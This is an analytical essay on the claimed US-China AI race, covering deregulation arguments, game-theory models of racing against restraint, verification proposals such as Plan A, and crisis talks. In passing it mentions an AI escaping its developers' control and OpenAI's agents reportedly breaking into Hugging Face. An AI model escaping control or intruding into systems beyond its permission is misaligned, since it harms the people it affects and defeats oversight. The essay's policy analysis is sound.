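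Ó hÉigeartaigh stresses that many people who spread the story benefit from it through investment or lighter regulation. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, likewise calls the supposed arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms". These incentives are a good reason to check what companies say about China, but they don't show that the companies are wrong. A chip company would have commercial reasons to warn about Chinese competition whether or not the competition was real.

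### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks whether the race justifies weaker rules, leaving aside whether the race is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to beat its rival, and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". People who hold this belief think the extra speed is worth more than any reduction in risk from oversight, and expect to write the rules after they have won.

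American politicians in both parties cite competition with China when they argue about AI regulation, but they don't always draw the same conclusion. When Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, announced a 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which passed the House that year but did not become law, warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Democrats have also spoken of winning, but have argued that well-designed safeguards would help. Google cited national security when it asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, much as OpenAI did in Lehane's letter.

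Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, where senior officials also describe AI as a strategic contest. His main example is the generative AI rules that Beijing issued in July 2023. The final version dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept security assessments and strict control of political content. Another legal scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, has argued that Beijing's lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

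This part of his case is weaker, as Abiri partly acknowledges. Beijing doesn't publish its internal debates, so he has to infer officials' motives from speeches and successive drafts. Beijing might have made the same changes in 2023 simply to help its economy grow. At the time, Reuters attributed them to Beijing's wish to support the industry.

Abiri then argues that the sacrifice fails even as a security policy. It would make sense only if deregulation produced a lasting lead, if rules slowed developers down, and if going faster made the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions.

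Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Gaining a few months is not worth permanently weakening a country's rules. Anthropic would blame loopholes in the chip controls, but that is a reason to close the loopholes, not to drop safety rules. Amodei wants both a lead and domestic regulation, so Abiri's criticism applies more to Lehane's 2025 letter than to Amodei's recent essays.

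Abiri's claim that good rules need not slow developers is harder to assess. A company can benefit from clear rules because it knows what it will be liable for. But as he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Carmakers had years to adapt, though, while a two-month safety review could use up most of an AI developer's lead if its nearest rival is only three months behind.

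The security argument matters most for governments. Abiri borrows its structure from Amodei, who divided AI's dangers into near, medium and long term for the US Senate in 2023. In the near term, fewer rules on disclosure and liability make cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation easier. In the medium term, frontier models could guide small groups in making a biological weapon, unless somebody screens the models and the orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, rivals who fear each other might deploy an AGI that neither can control. In each case, a country's own unsafe products can harm it, whether or not it is ahead of its rival.

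American rules can't stop someone from misusing a Chinese model whose weights are already public, which limits what one country can achieve alone. But this does little to support deregulation, because removing the safeguards from American models would give attackers more models to misuse.

Abiri calls the appeal to national security a "nearly irresistible argument" against serious regulation. But state laws on frontier safety and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggest the argument is easier to resist than Abiri claims.

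### How the story could make itself true

Even a false story about a race could start a real one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection from Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project whose contributors think the race framing gets most of its power this way. The process would work roughly as follows, starting in America.

1. Prominent Americans announce that China is racing for superintelligence and will dominate the world if it wins. This step is shown.
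2. The US government repeats the claim and acts on it, by restricting chips or relaxing rules. It is shown that officials give the race as a reason, but only argued that they would have acted differently without it.
3. Chinese officials and researchers conclude that America wants dominance and will not hold back. A few personal accounts support this step.
4. Chinese advocates of safety rules lose ground to people who want to go faster. This is argued, with one account behind it.
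5. China changes its programme, by putting more resources into frontier systems or spending less effort on safety. This step is argued and nobody has shown it.

If China did all this, Americans could point to the new programme as proof that they had been right from the start.

Talk of a race is easy to find in American politics. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

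The link between claims and policy is less clear. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the consultant Paul Triolo, describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of AI in general became concern about China. American policymakers began to fear that China would reach AGI first and gain an advantage from it, and sweeping export controls followed in October 2022. But the same story was later used to support the opposite policy. According to Transformer, the Biden administration wanted to beat China by withholding chips, while Trump's adviser David Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. If people can use the idea of a race to justify both withholding chips and selling them, that idea may affect how easily a policy wins support more than which policy a government chooses.

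The best evidence from the Chinese side is a remark made at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan's opening line describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was there when a Chinese participant complained that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is what the theory predicts, but it is one person's complaint and doesn't show that anyone in Beijing rejected a safety rule because of the plan.

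Writers who expect a change in China's programme mostly reason about what China might do. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (August 2024) argues that if Beijing takes the threat of Western domination seriously, it might well act pre-emptively. Rendall and colleagues write that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Formal theory gives a reason why exaggeration would be dangerous. Trager's *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) models each side as dividing its resources between making a technology more powerful and making it safe. A side that overestimates its rival may put too much into power, which increases the risk of disaster.

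The clearest example of something like the whole sequence began with Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, which alarmed American technology and defence circles almost at once. Companies then cited China as they pressed the Pentagon to do more with AI, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase had other causes, including rapid progress in AI. Still, the evidence that China's public ambitions affected the American programme is stronger than any evidence produced so far that American rhetoric has affected Chinese policy.

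Whether China would respond also matters for the basic case for racing. People who favour a race often picture it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that racing makes a country's opponent more likely to race too.

An example with made-up values shows how this could reverse the conclusion. Suppose America values racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual racing at 2, and holding back alone at 1. Let *p* be the chance that China races if America holds back, and *q* the chance that it races if America does. Holding back is then worth 3 − 2*p* on average, and racing is worth 4 − 2*q*, so restraint is better only if *q* is more than 0.5 higher than *p*. America should race if China would race 80% of the time either way, but hold back if China would race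 20% of the time when America holds back and 90% of the time when America races.

### Objections and replies

Some critics reply that the rivalry has material causes and would continue even if no one called it a race. Both countries want AI for their armed forces, and the United States is trying to keep advanced chips from China. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American export controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

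Ó hÉigeartaigh can accept most of this, because he disputes the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and permanent dominance. Two countries can compete over chips and drones without believing that whoever is ahead in 2028 will rule the world. That belief makes compromise much harder, because it implies that the loser could never recover, as it could from an ordinary competition. Still, the objection is a reason to expect less from better language while the chip controls remain.

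Chinese leaders also talk about strategic competition in AI themselves, which is awkward for Ó hÉigeartaigh. Abiri even writes that Party leaders frame it as a "zero-sum contest for national survival", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the story is almost entirely American. The usual reply is that Chinese leaders mostly mean self-sufficiency in chips and the use of AI across the economy. If so, they are competing hard for something other than superintelligence. But this reply relies heavily on public statements, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". Outsiders would not be able to detect a secret programme, at least for a while.

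Another objection is that a country that stops talking about its rival may be unprepared when the rival acts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) calls vigilance critical and the threat from the Chinese Communist Party very real, though it warns against declaring arms races everywhere. If China did decide to pursue superintelligence, the first clear signs might come too late for America to respond.

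Critics of the race story reply that they want better information about China, not silence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, told Transformer that the greatest risk is that American policymakers will work from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's priorities. An official who is sure that Beijing wants AGI may miss what it is actually doing. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that American superiority in AI can be useful at the margin and worth protecting, but that this does not justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive. That argument is fairly convincing about safety rules but less so about preparations that take years, such as building data centres, because a government may have to start them before it knows what China intends.

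Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, questions the assumption that faster AI development is more dangerous. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when each side may misjudge the other. Faster development could shorten that period and make relations more stable, but only if AGI's arrival made clear what capabilities each side had. Rendall and colleagues expect the opposite, because a sudden jump in AI capabilities could make a rival fear that it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent.

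## The view that both countries would gain from agreed limits

People who favour agreed limits on AI argue that America and China, each caring only about its own survival and prosperity, could both do better by holding back as long as the other does too. They don't usually claim that the two countries trust each other. If they are right, an agreement doesn't need goodwill, only a shared belief that a race is dangerous and good information about what the other side is doing.

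### Two games

The usual case against restraint treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would be better off if neither did. America would race whatever China did, either to win outright if China held back or to avoid losing if China raced. The same reasoning applies to China, so each side would break a promise to hold back even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

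In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if he expects his partner to do the same, and to hunt a hare if he doesn't. Either cooperation or hunting alone is therefore stable once both hunters expect it. Some writers on AI call this game a trust dilemma.

A country that knew its rival was holding back would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it would hold back too. People who think the winner would dominate the world, and could probably control its own AI, will see a prisoner's dilemma. Those who think that even racing ahead unopposed risks war or loss of control, for a prize that may not last, will see a stag hunt. Anyone who shares Tegmark's view that the race is suicidal will see no dilemma, because racing is then a mistake whatever the rival does.

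### Changing the estimates

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its values until it becomes a stag hunt. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one country at each stage. They warn that only the order of the numbers means much.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
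| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They first lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1. They list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines, and point out that better methods for making AI do what its designers intend would address only one. Haste also hurts safety research, because if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

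But this change doesn't affect the decision. Racing still scores 4 against 3 for restraint if the rival holds back, and 1 against 0 if the rival races. Most warnings about an AI race are about how bad it would be for everyone, but in a prisoner's dilemma both players can accept that and still race.

Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring domination. The leader might need to be many generations ahead, and a rival could catch up by stealing its models or slow it down with sabotage. They rate AI companies' computer security at two or three on a five-level scale whose top level would stop a determined state. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. This is true only in a strict sense, because racing is now exactly as good as restraint if the rival holds back, and still better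 if the rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival would therefore still do better to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last change reverses the result by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can share safety research, agree on tests and lower the risk of war. Suppose the rival will hold back with probability *h*, whatever the first country does. Restraint is then worth 5*h* and racing is worth 3*h* + (1 − *h*), or 1 + 2*h*, so restraint is better if *h* is above one third.

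The result therefore depends heavily on how much good an agreement would do, which is hard to estimate because none exists. A critic who expects a weak agreement could leave the value at 3. But the matrix may also overstate the value of racing alone. A country that races alone can still lose control of its AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not deduct separately for that risk. If racing alone were worth only 2, the game would be a stag hunt even without any extra gains from cooperation.

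### The trap in a decisive advantage

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) address people who want to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing would be disastrous.

If China believed an American project would soon leave it unable to defend itself, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for America to avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then China wouldn't be racing and America would have no need to. America might hide the project, but its data centres and power use would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that America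 would have no time to spare for safety. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to use part of a lead to work on safety, since a lead long enough to be useful may also be long enough to frighten China into attacking.

Winning the race would also be dangerous. An AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to stage a coup.

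Rendall and colleagues are less sure that there would be a war. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But officials who are too sceptical to start a war over superintelligence are also unlikely to make concessions in a treaty about it.

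Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government that fears catastrophe might still race. In their example, America is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. America goes ahead, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if America remained just as afraid of China and just as confident in its own engineers. If America also counted the benefits of success, inspections would have to cut that chance further.

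### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to find when pausing is in a country's own interest. In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide once whether to race or pause. Racing is faster, but a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning after a pause carries no such risk.

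In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. If the winner's AI escapes control, both countries lose *C*. The model lets *C* be greater than 1, so the loss from a catastrophe can exceed the gain from a safe win. An earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not allow this.

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Here Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes, so a high σ makes a lead count for less. Let *L* be a country's chance of losing such an even contest, *s* the chance that racing stays safe (0.85), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ the boost from racing. The country should then pause under these conditions:

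- If its rival pauses: *C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1
- If its rival races: *C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched countries, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing while the rival pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Pausing is then worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better once *C* exceeds about 1.6. If the rival races, a country that pauses wins only 18% of the time, and pausing is better only when *C* exceeds about 8.9.

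Below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses no matter what the other does. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or the outcome is less certain. They are about 0.8 and 5.9 with *W* at 0.7, and about 0.8 and 2.2 with σ doubled to 0.2.

A gap between the countries makes agreement harder in one respect. If America's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning an even contest, and the other values stay the same, America should pause whatever China does once *C* passes about 1.4, because it would probably win anyway. China should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because America's pause gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these values, where America should pause and China should race, "Subversion".

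The word "pause" is misleading in this model, because a country that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. The model therefore shows when two countries would prefer careful development to hasty development. A ban would be harder to accept because it would leave both without superintelligence. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government facing an election may not act in the country's long-term interest.

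They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, citing open letters, polls and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Much of this evidence is American or British, and some of it is out of date. They count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of growing concern, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question.

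### Pacing the frontier

For the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress proposed that the two governments discuss "pacing the frontier", a phrase from an open letter by employees of AI companies, and prepare ways of slowing development if human control began to fail. It did not ask either government to slow down yet.

It suggested five results for the talks:

1. A direct line for urgent warnings about AI safety.
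2. A narrow, shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public.
5. A statement by Trump and Xi about the risk of losing control.

A shared definition of a genuine threat would matter most when one country later asked the other for restraint. Without it, Beijing would see an American request to slow down after an accident as an attempt to protect American companies. Chinese state television had called for a distinction between genuine threats and "merely technological competition", which gave the two sides a starting point for a definition.

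The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party would take part out of self-interest. An out-of-control AI could cause chaos and threaten the Party's rule, and the Party probably thinks an American company in a hurry is more likely to build one than Chinese companies that the Party believes it can manage. So it would want to know what Washington was doing to restrain American developers. This is an American reading of Chinese interests, but it explains why a government with no sympathy for American aims might still want a deal.

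Publishing safety research is the easiest of the five steps, because it can help even if the other side gives nothing back. Rendall and colleagues compare it to America's Cold War decision to share information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The main difficulty is commercial, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product.

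On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress saw some hope in this, because Chinese willingness to cooperate might change his mind. But he could have said the same thing whether he would pause if he expected China to do so, as in a stag hunt, or would race regardless, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The only way to find out would be to ask what America would do if China offered a pause that inspectors could check.

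### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is far more ambitious. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario and called its central proposal "Plan A" to make clear that it was a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an American president proposes a deal to China in the late 2020s, and action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the deal would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

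The deal described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* begins with each country declaring its compute. All new training runs then pause, though companies can keep running their existing models. America and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that inspectors from the other country can audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek later resume training under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same time. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems roughly match the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

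Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, gives the group's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

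Plan A is a temporary measure, meant to last until the safety research is finished. The AI Futures Project expects any agreement to collapse eventually, and Astral Codex Ten points to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which America left after less than three years, and to the New START treaty, which expired in 2026. If the deal breaks down early, each side could use kill switches to destroy chips that the other had built under it, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter agreement, in which America and China lead a coalition that caps the amount of computation in a training run until development is safe.

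Supporters of faster progress object to any delay, but Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and the scenario includes enormous economic growth in the 2030s. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. Two governments that could monitor each other's data centres might still fail to agree on when to raise the limits.

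Astral Codex Ten argues that China would agree to limits because it shares America's worries and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. An enforced tie differs from the "Subversion" case because inspections would stop China from overtaking while America paused. But America would lose its lead, so an American president would accept a tie only if he thought that continuing to race was dangerous even for the leader.

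### If a government doubts the danger

All these arguments weaken if one government thinks the risk is small. Suppose racing in Roussel and colleagues' model gave the same boost but carried a 1% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%. In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched countries, *C* would have to reach about 38, rather than 1.6, before a country did better by pausing when its rival paused. A government that trusts its engineers to keep the risk low is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it agrees that losing control would be terrible.

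Katzke and Futerman reply that a government can't consistently expect a decisive advantage while dismissing the danger of losing control. Only a very sudden jump in capabilities would put one country so far ahead, and that is when control is most likely to fail. This is a good answer to Aschenbrenner, but many officials don't expect such a jump. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the dominant aim in American politics is a general technological advantage over China. They argue that America can pursue this without racing to superintelligence, so a narrow agreement could leave most of the competition unrestricted.

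Evidence may persuade doubters better than game theory. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to let Chinese officials ask questions. A government's warnings about the future are more believable if it also admits to an accident of its own.

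### Secret projects

Some former diplomats doubt that arms control can work for AI, but Katzke and Futerman argue that verification does not have to be perfect. In their version of the stag hunt, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those values, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

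That low figure depends on treating defeat as only slightly worse than a race, which people who fear Chinese dominance deny. If holding back alone were worth −20 instead of 0, a country would need to be about 72% sure that its rival would also hold back. Inspections would then have to be much better, though they would not need to be perfect.

Inspectors may be able to provide that much confidence for a while. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on all military AI would probably fail, because military and civilian systems look alike and inspectors would learn too many secrets. A superintelligence project is easier to detect because it needs enormous data centres that satellites can see. They add that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or train with much less computation.

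Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so they see more promise in joint safety research than in limits on capabilities. Plan A is also meant to slow work on algorithms, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the plan would still let researchers publish their discoveries. Kokotajlo answered that banning such discussion would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe.

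The commenter wanted Chinese and American officials to supervise each other's laboratories while keeping the most dangerous discoveries secret from everyone else. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know how to build a superintelligence with few chips, and either could do it in secret. The agreement would then hold only if each government was too afraid of superintelligence to build one even when sure that nobody would find out.

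## The view that the two should compete and talk only about crises

The Trump administration wants American developers to go as fast as they can, because it thinks limits on AI development would be a mistake. It also wants a way to warn China if something goes wrong. Many Americans who have negotiated with Beijing recommend much the same policy because they doubt that talks with China could produce any limits.

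### The administration's case

The administration set out its doctrine in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover. The plan opens with a statement by Trump that calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, three senior officials predict that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. They compare the contest to the space race, which had a much smaller prize than the dominance Trump calls for. The comparison suggests that defeat would be bearable, since the Soviet Union lost the race to the moon and remained a superpower for two more decades.

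To win, the White House wants to remove obstacles to AI at home and create them for China. Its plan, archived as the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs agencies to look for regulations to repeal and to consider giving less AI funding to states with burdensome rules. It also calls for tighter chip controls, including location checks built into the chips, and for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules. Its chapter on diplomacy proposes no talks with Beijing. Two months later Michael Kratsios, one of the three officials, told the UN Security Council that America rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

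The plan does cover some of the dangers. It concedes that engineers often can't explain why a model produced an output, and proposes a research programme on the problem. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Government testers would check whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, partly because America is ahead and its adversaries will probably soon have models with the same risks.

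On this reasoning, a lead gives America early warning that it can benefit from without an agreement with China. But early warning can't stop a Chinese developer from losing control of a model, and it doesn't help Beijing tell an American accident from an American attack.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He thought such talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He explained his approach most clearly in a speech on November 10, when he said the two countries would keep competing but would talk to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China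 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Bessent still treats losing the lead as the greater danger. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He later told Congress that the administration was looking for "the optimal growth rate", one that accounted for both innovation and security. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* also quotes him saying it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Someone who believes this will probably reject a safety measure that delays America by several months, though they can accept one that causes no delay.

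### Trump on guardrails

Trump's own statements are harder to reconcile. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that "we can put guardrails" on AI. But he offered no specific rules and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a post quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026). That month he also told Nvidia's chief executive, over speakerphone at a conference, that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax".

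After Democrats won the midterm elections, he was more accommodating. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November, as long as they did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* adds that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. In the same interview, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he said that China had no guardrails. This is wrong, because China has a model registry and security assessments. It has also stayed close behind America while regulating its developers, which weakens his argument.

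Then on November 19 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that America opposed certain kinds of regulation. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, which relies on White House press pool reports, gives it as "robust regulation". Only the first wording would leave room for strict American rules. Both versions continue with a rejection of anything that would "control" or "stifle" the technology, so "robust regulation" may be closer to what he meant.

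Most of this is consistent if Trump accepts restrictions he can impose and lift himself but objects to ones that would bind him. He forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and let them return within weeks. An incident channel also fits, because it obliges nobody to slow down. His offer to work with Democrats fits less well, since a new law could outlast his presidency.

A president's discretion is of little use to China, though, because Beijing can't know when he will use it. American chip policy is no easier to predict. Bessent told Congress that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important", months after Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

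Talk of winning did not prevent a narrow agreement. Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in the same month that he and Xi agreed on the incident channel. But when they met, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If talk of winning makes coordination harder, it is more likely to hinder agreements that would slow either side down.

### What former negotiators think is feasible

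Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, studied what such talks could achieve while he was a fellow at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He polled seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people involved in Track 2 talks on AI safety, which bring together private experts from the two countries. He published the results in ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit.

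Kimmel asked both groups to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue, scoring each from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, given the many ways talks between the two countries fail. Value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics as more than 50% feasible. One was nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement with China. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which companies in both countries use. The Track 2 participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

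Four topics did best on feasibility and value combined:

- the danger that current or near-future models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

This list does not include repairing open-source software. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help there, but that the repairs would require close cooperation. That would be difficult for two governments that hack each other, because either could use a flaw their engineers found together to break into computers that had not been repaired. He thinks the first three topics are easier because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. For example, neither would gain if a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen.

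The poll is very small, and Kimmel found the participants through his professional contacts and their referrals. If he averaged the scores, one former official rating a topic a point higher would have raised its average by about 0.14, which could push a borderline topic above 50%. He also didn't poll a group of Chinese officials, so the results show what Americans think Beijing would accept. The difference between his two groups is more informative than the exact ranking, but it could have several explanations. Former officials may know better how talks fail, or years of failure on other subjects may have made them too pessimistic. The participants in unofficial talks may also be more optimistic because people who think such talks are pointless probably don't attend them.

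### Why they doubt arms control

Supporters of agreed limits often point to nuclear treaties. Kimmel contrasts Plan A with the experience of former negotiators, and argues that the nuclear comparison leaves out what China is doing with its own weapons. China appears to be building towards parity with America instead of negotiating controls while it is behind, and Kimmel thinks this is the better parallel for AI.

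The Cold War gives this view some support. The Soviet Union signed its first agreement with America to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when its arsenal had roughly caught up. A country that accepts limits while it is behind may never catch up, so Beijing could see a proposed pause as a covert way to contain it. Arms control also requires each side to show the other what it has, and Kimmel says China is hesitant to be that transparent.

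This seems to conflict with Bessent's claim that China will talk because America is ahead. Both could be right if a government that is behind wants to learn its rival's plans but is unwilling to accept limits. A large American lead would then make talks more likely but an agreement on limits less likely. Plan A's enforced tie would avoid this problem only if Beijing believed that America meant to honour it.

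### Agreements that failed

Three precedents shape Kimmel's expectations. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two countries agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to its companies. The agreement soon broke down. Whether a theft violated it depended on the motive, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. If hackers took the design of a jet engine, for example, their government could say they had done it for the air force.

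An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it depended on words such as "malicious use" or on whether a threat was "genuine". Facts are easier to agree on than motives, so a duty to report that an AI agent had entered a power company's network, whatever the reason, would leave less to argue about.

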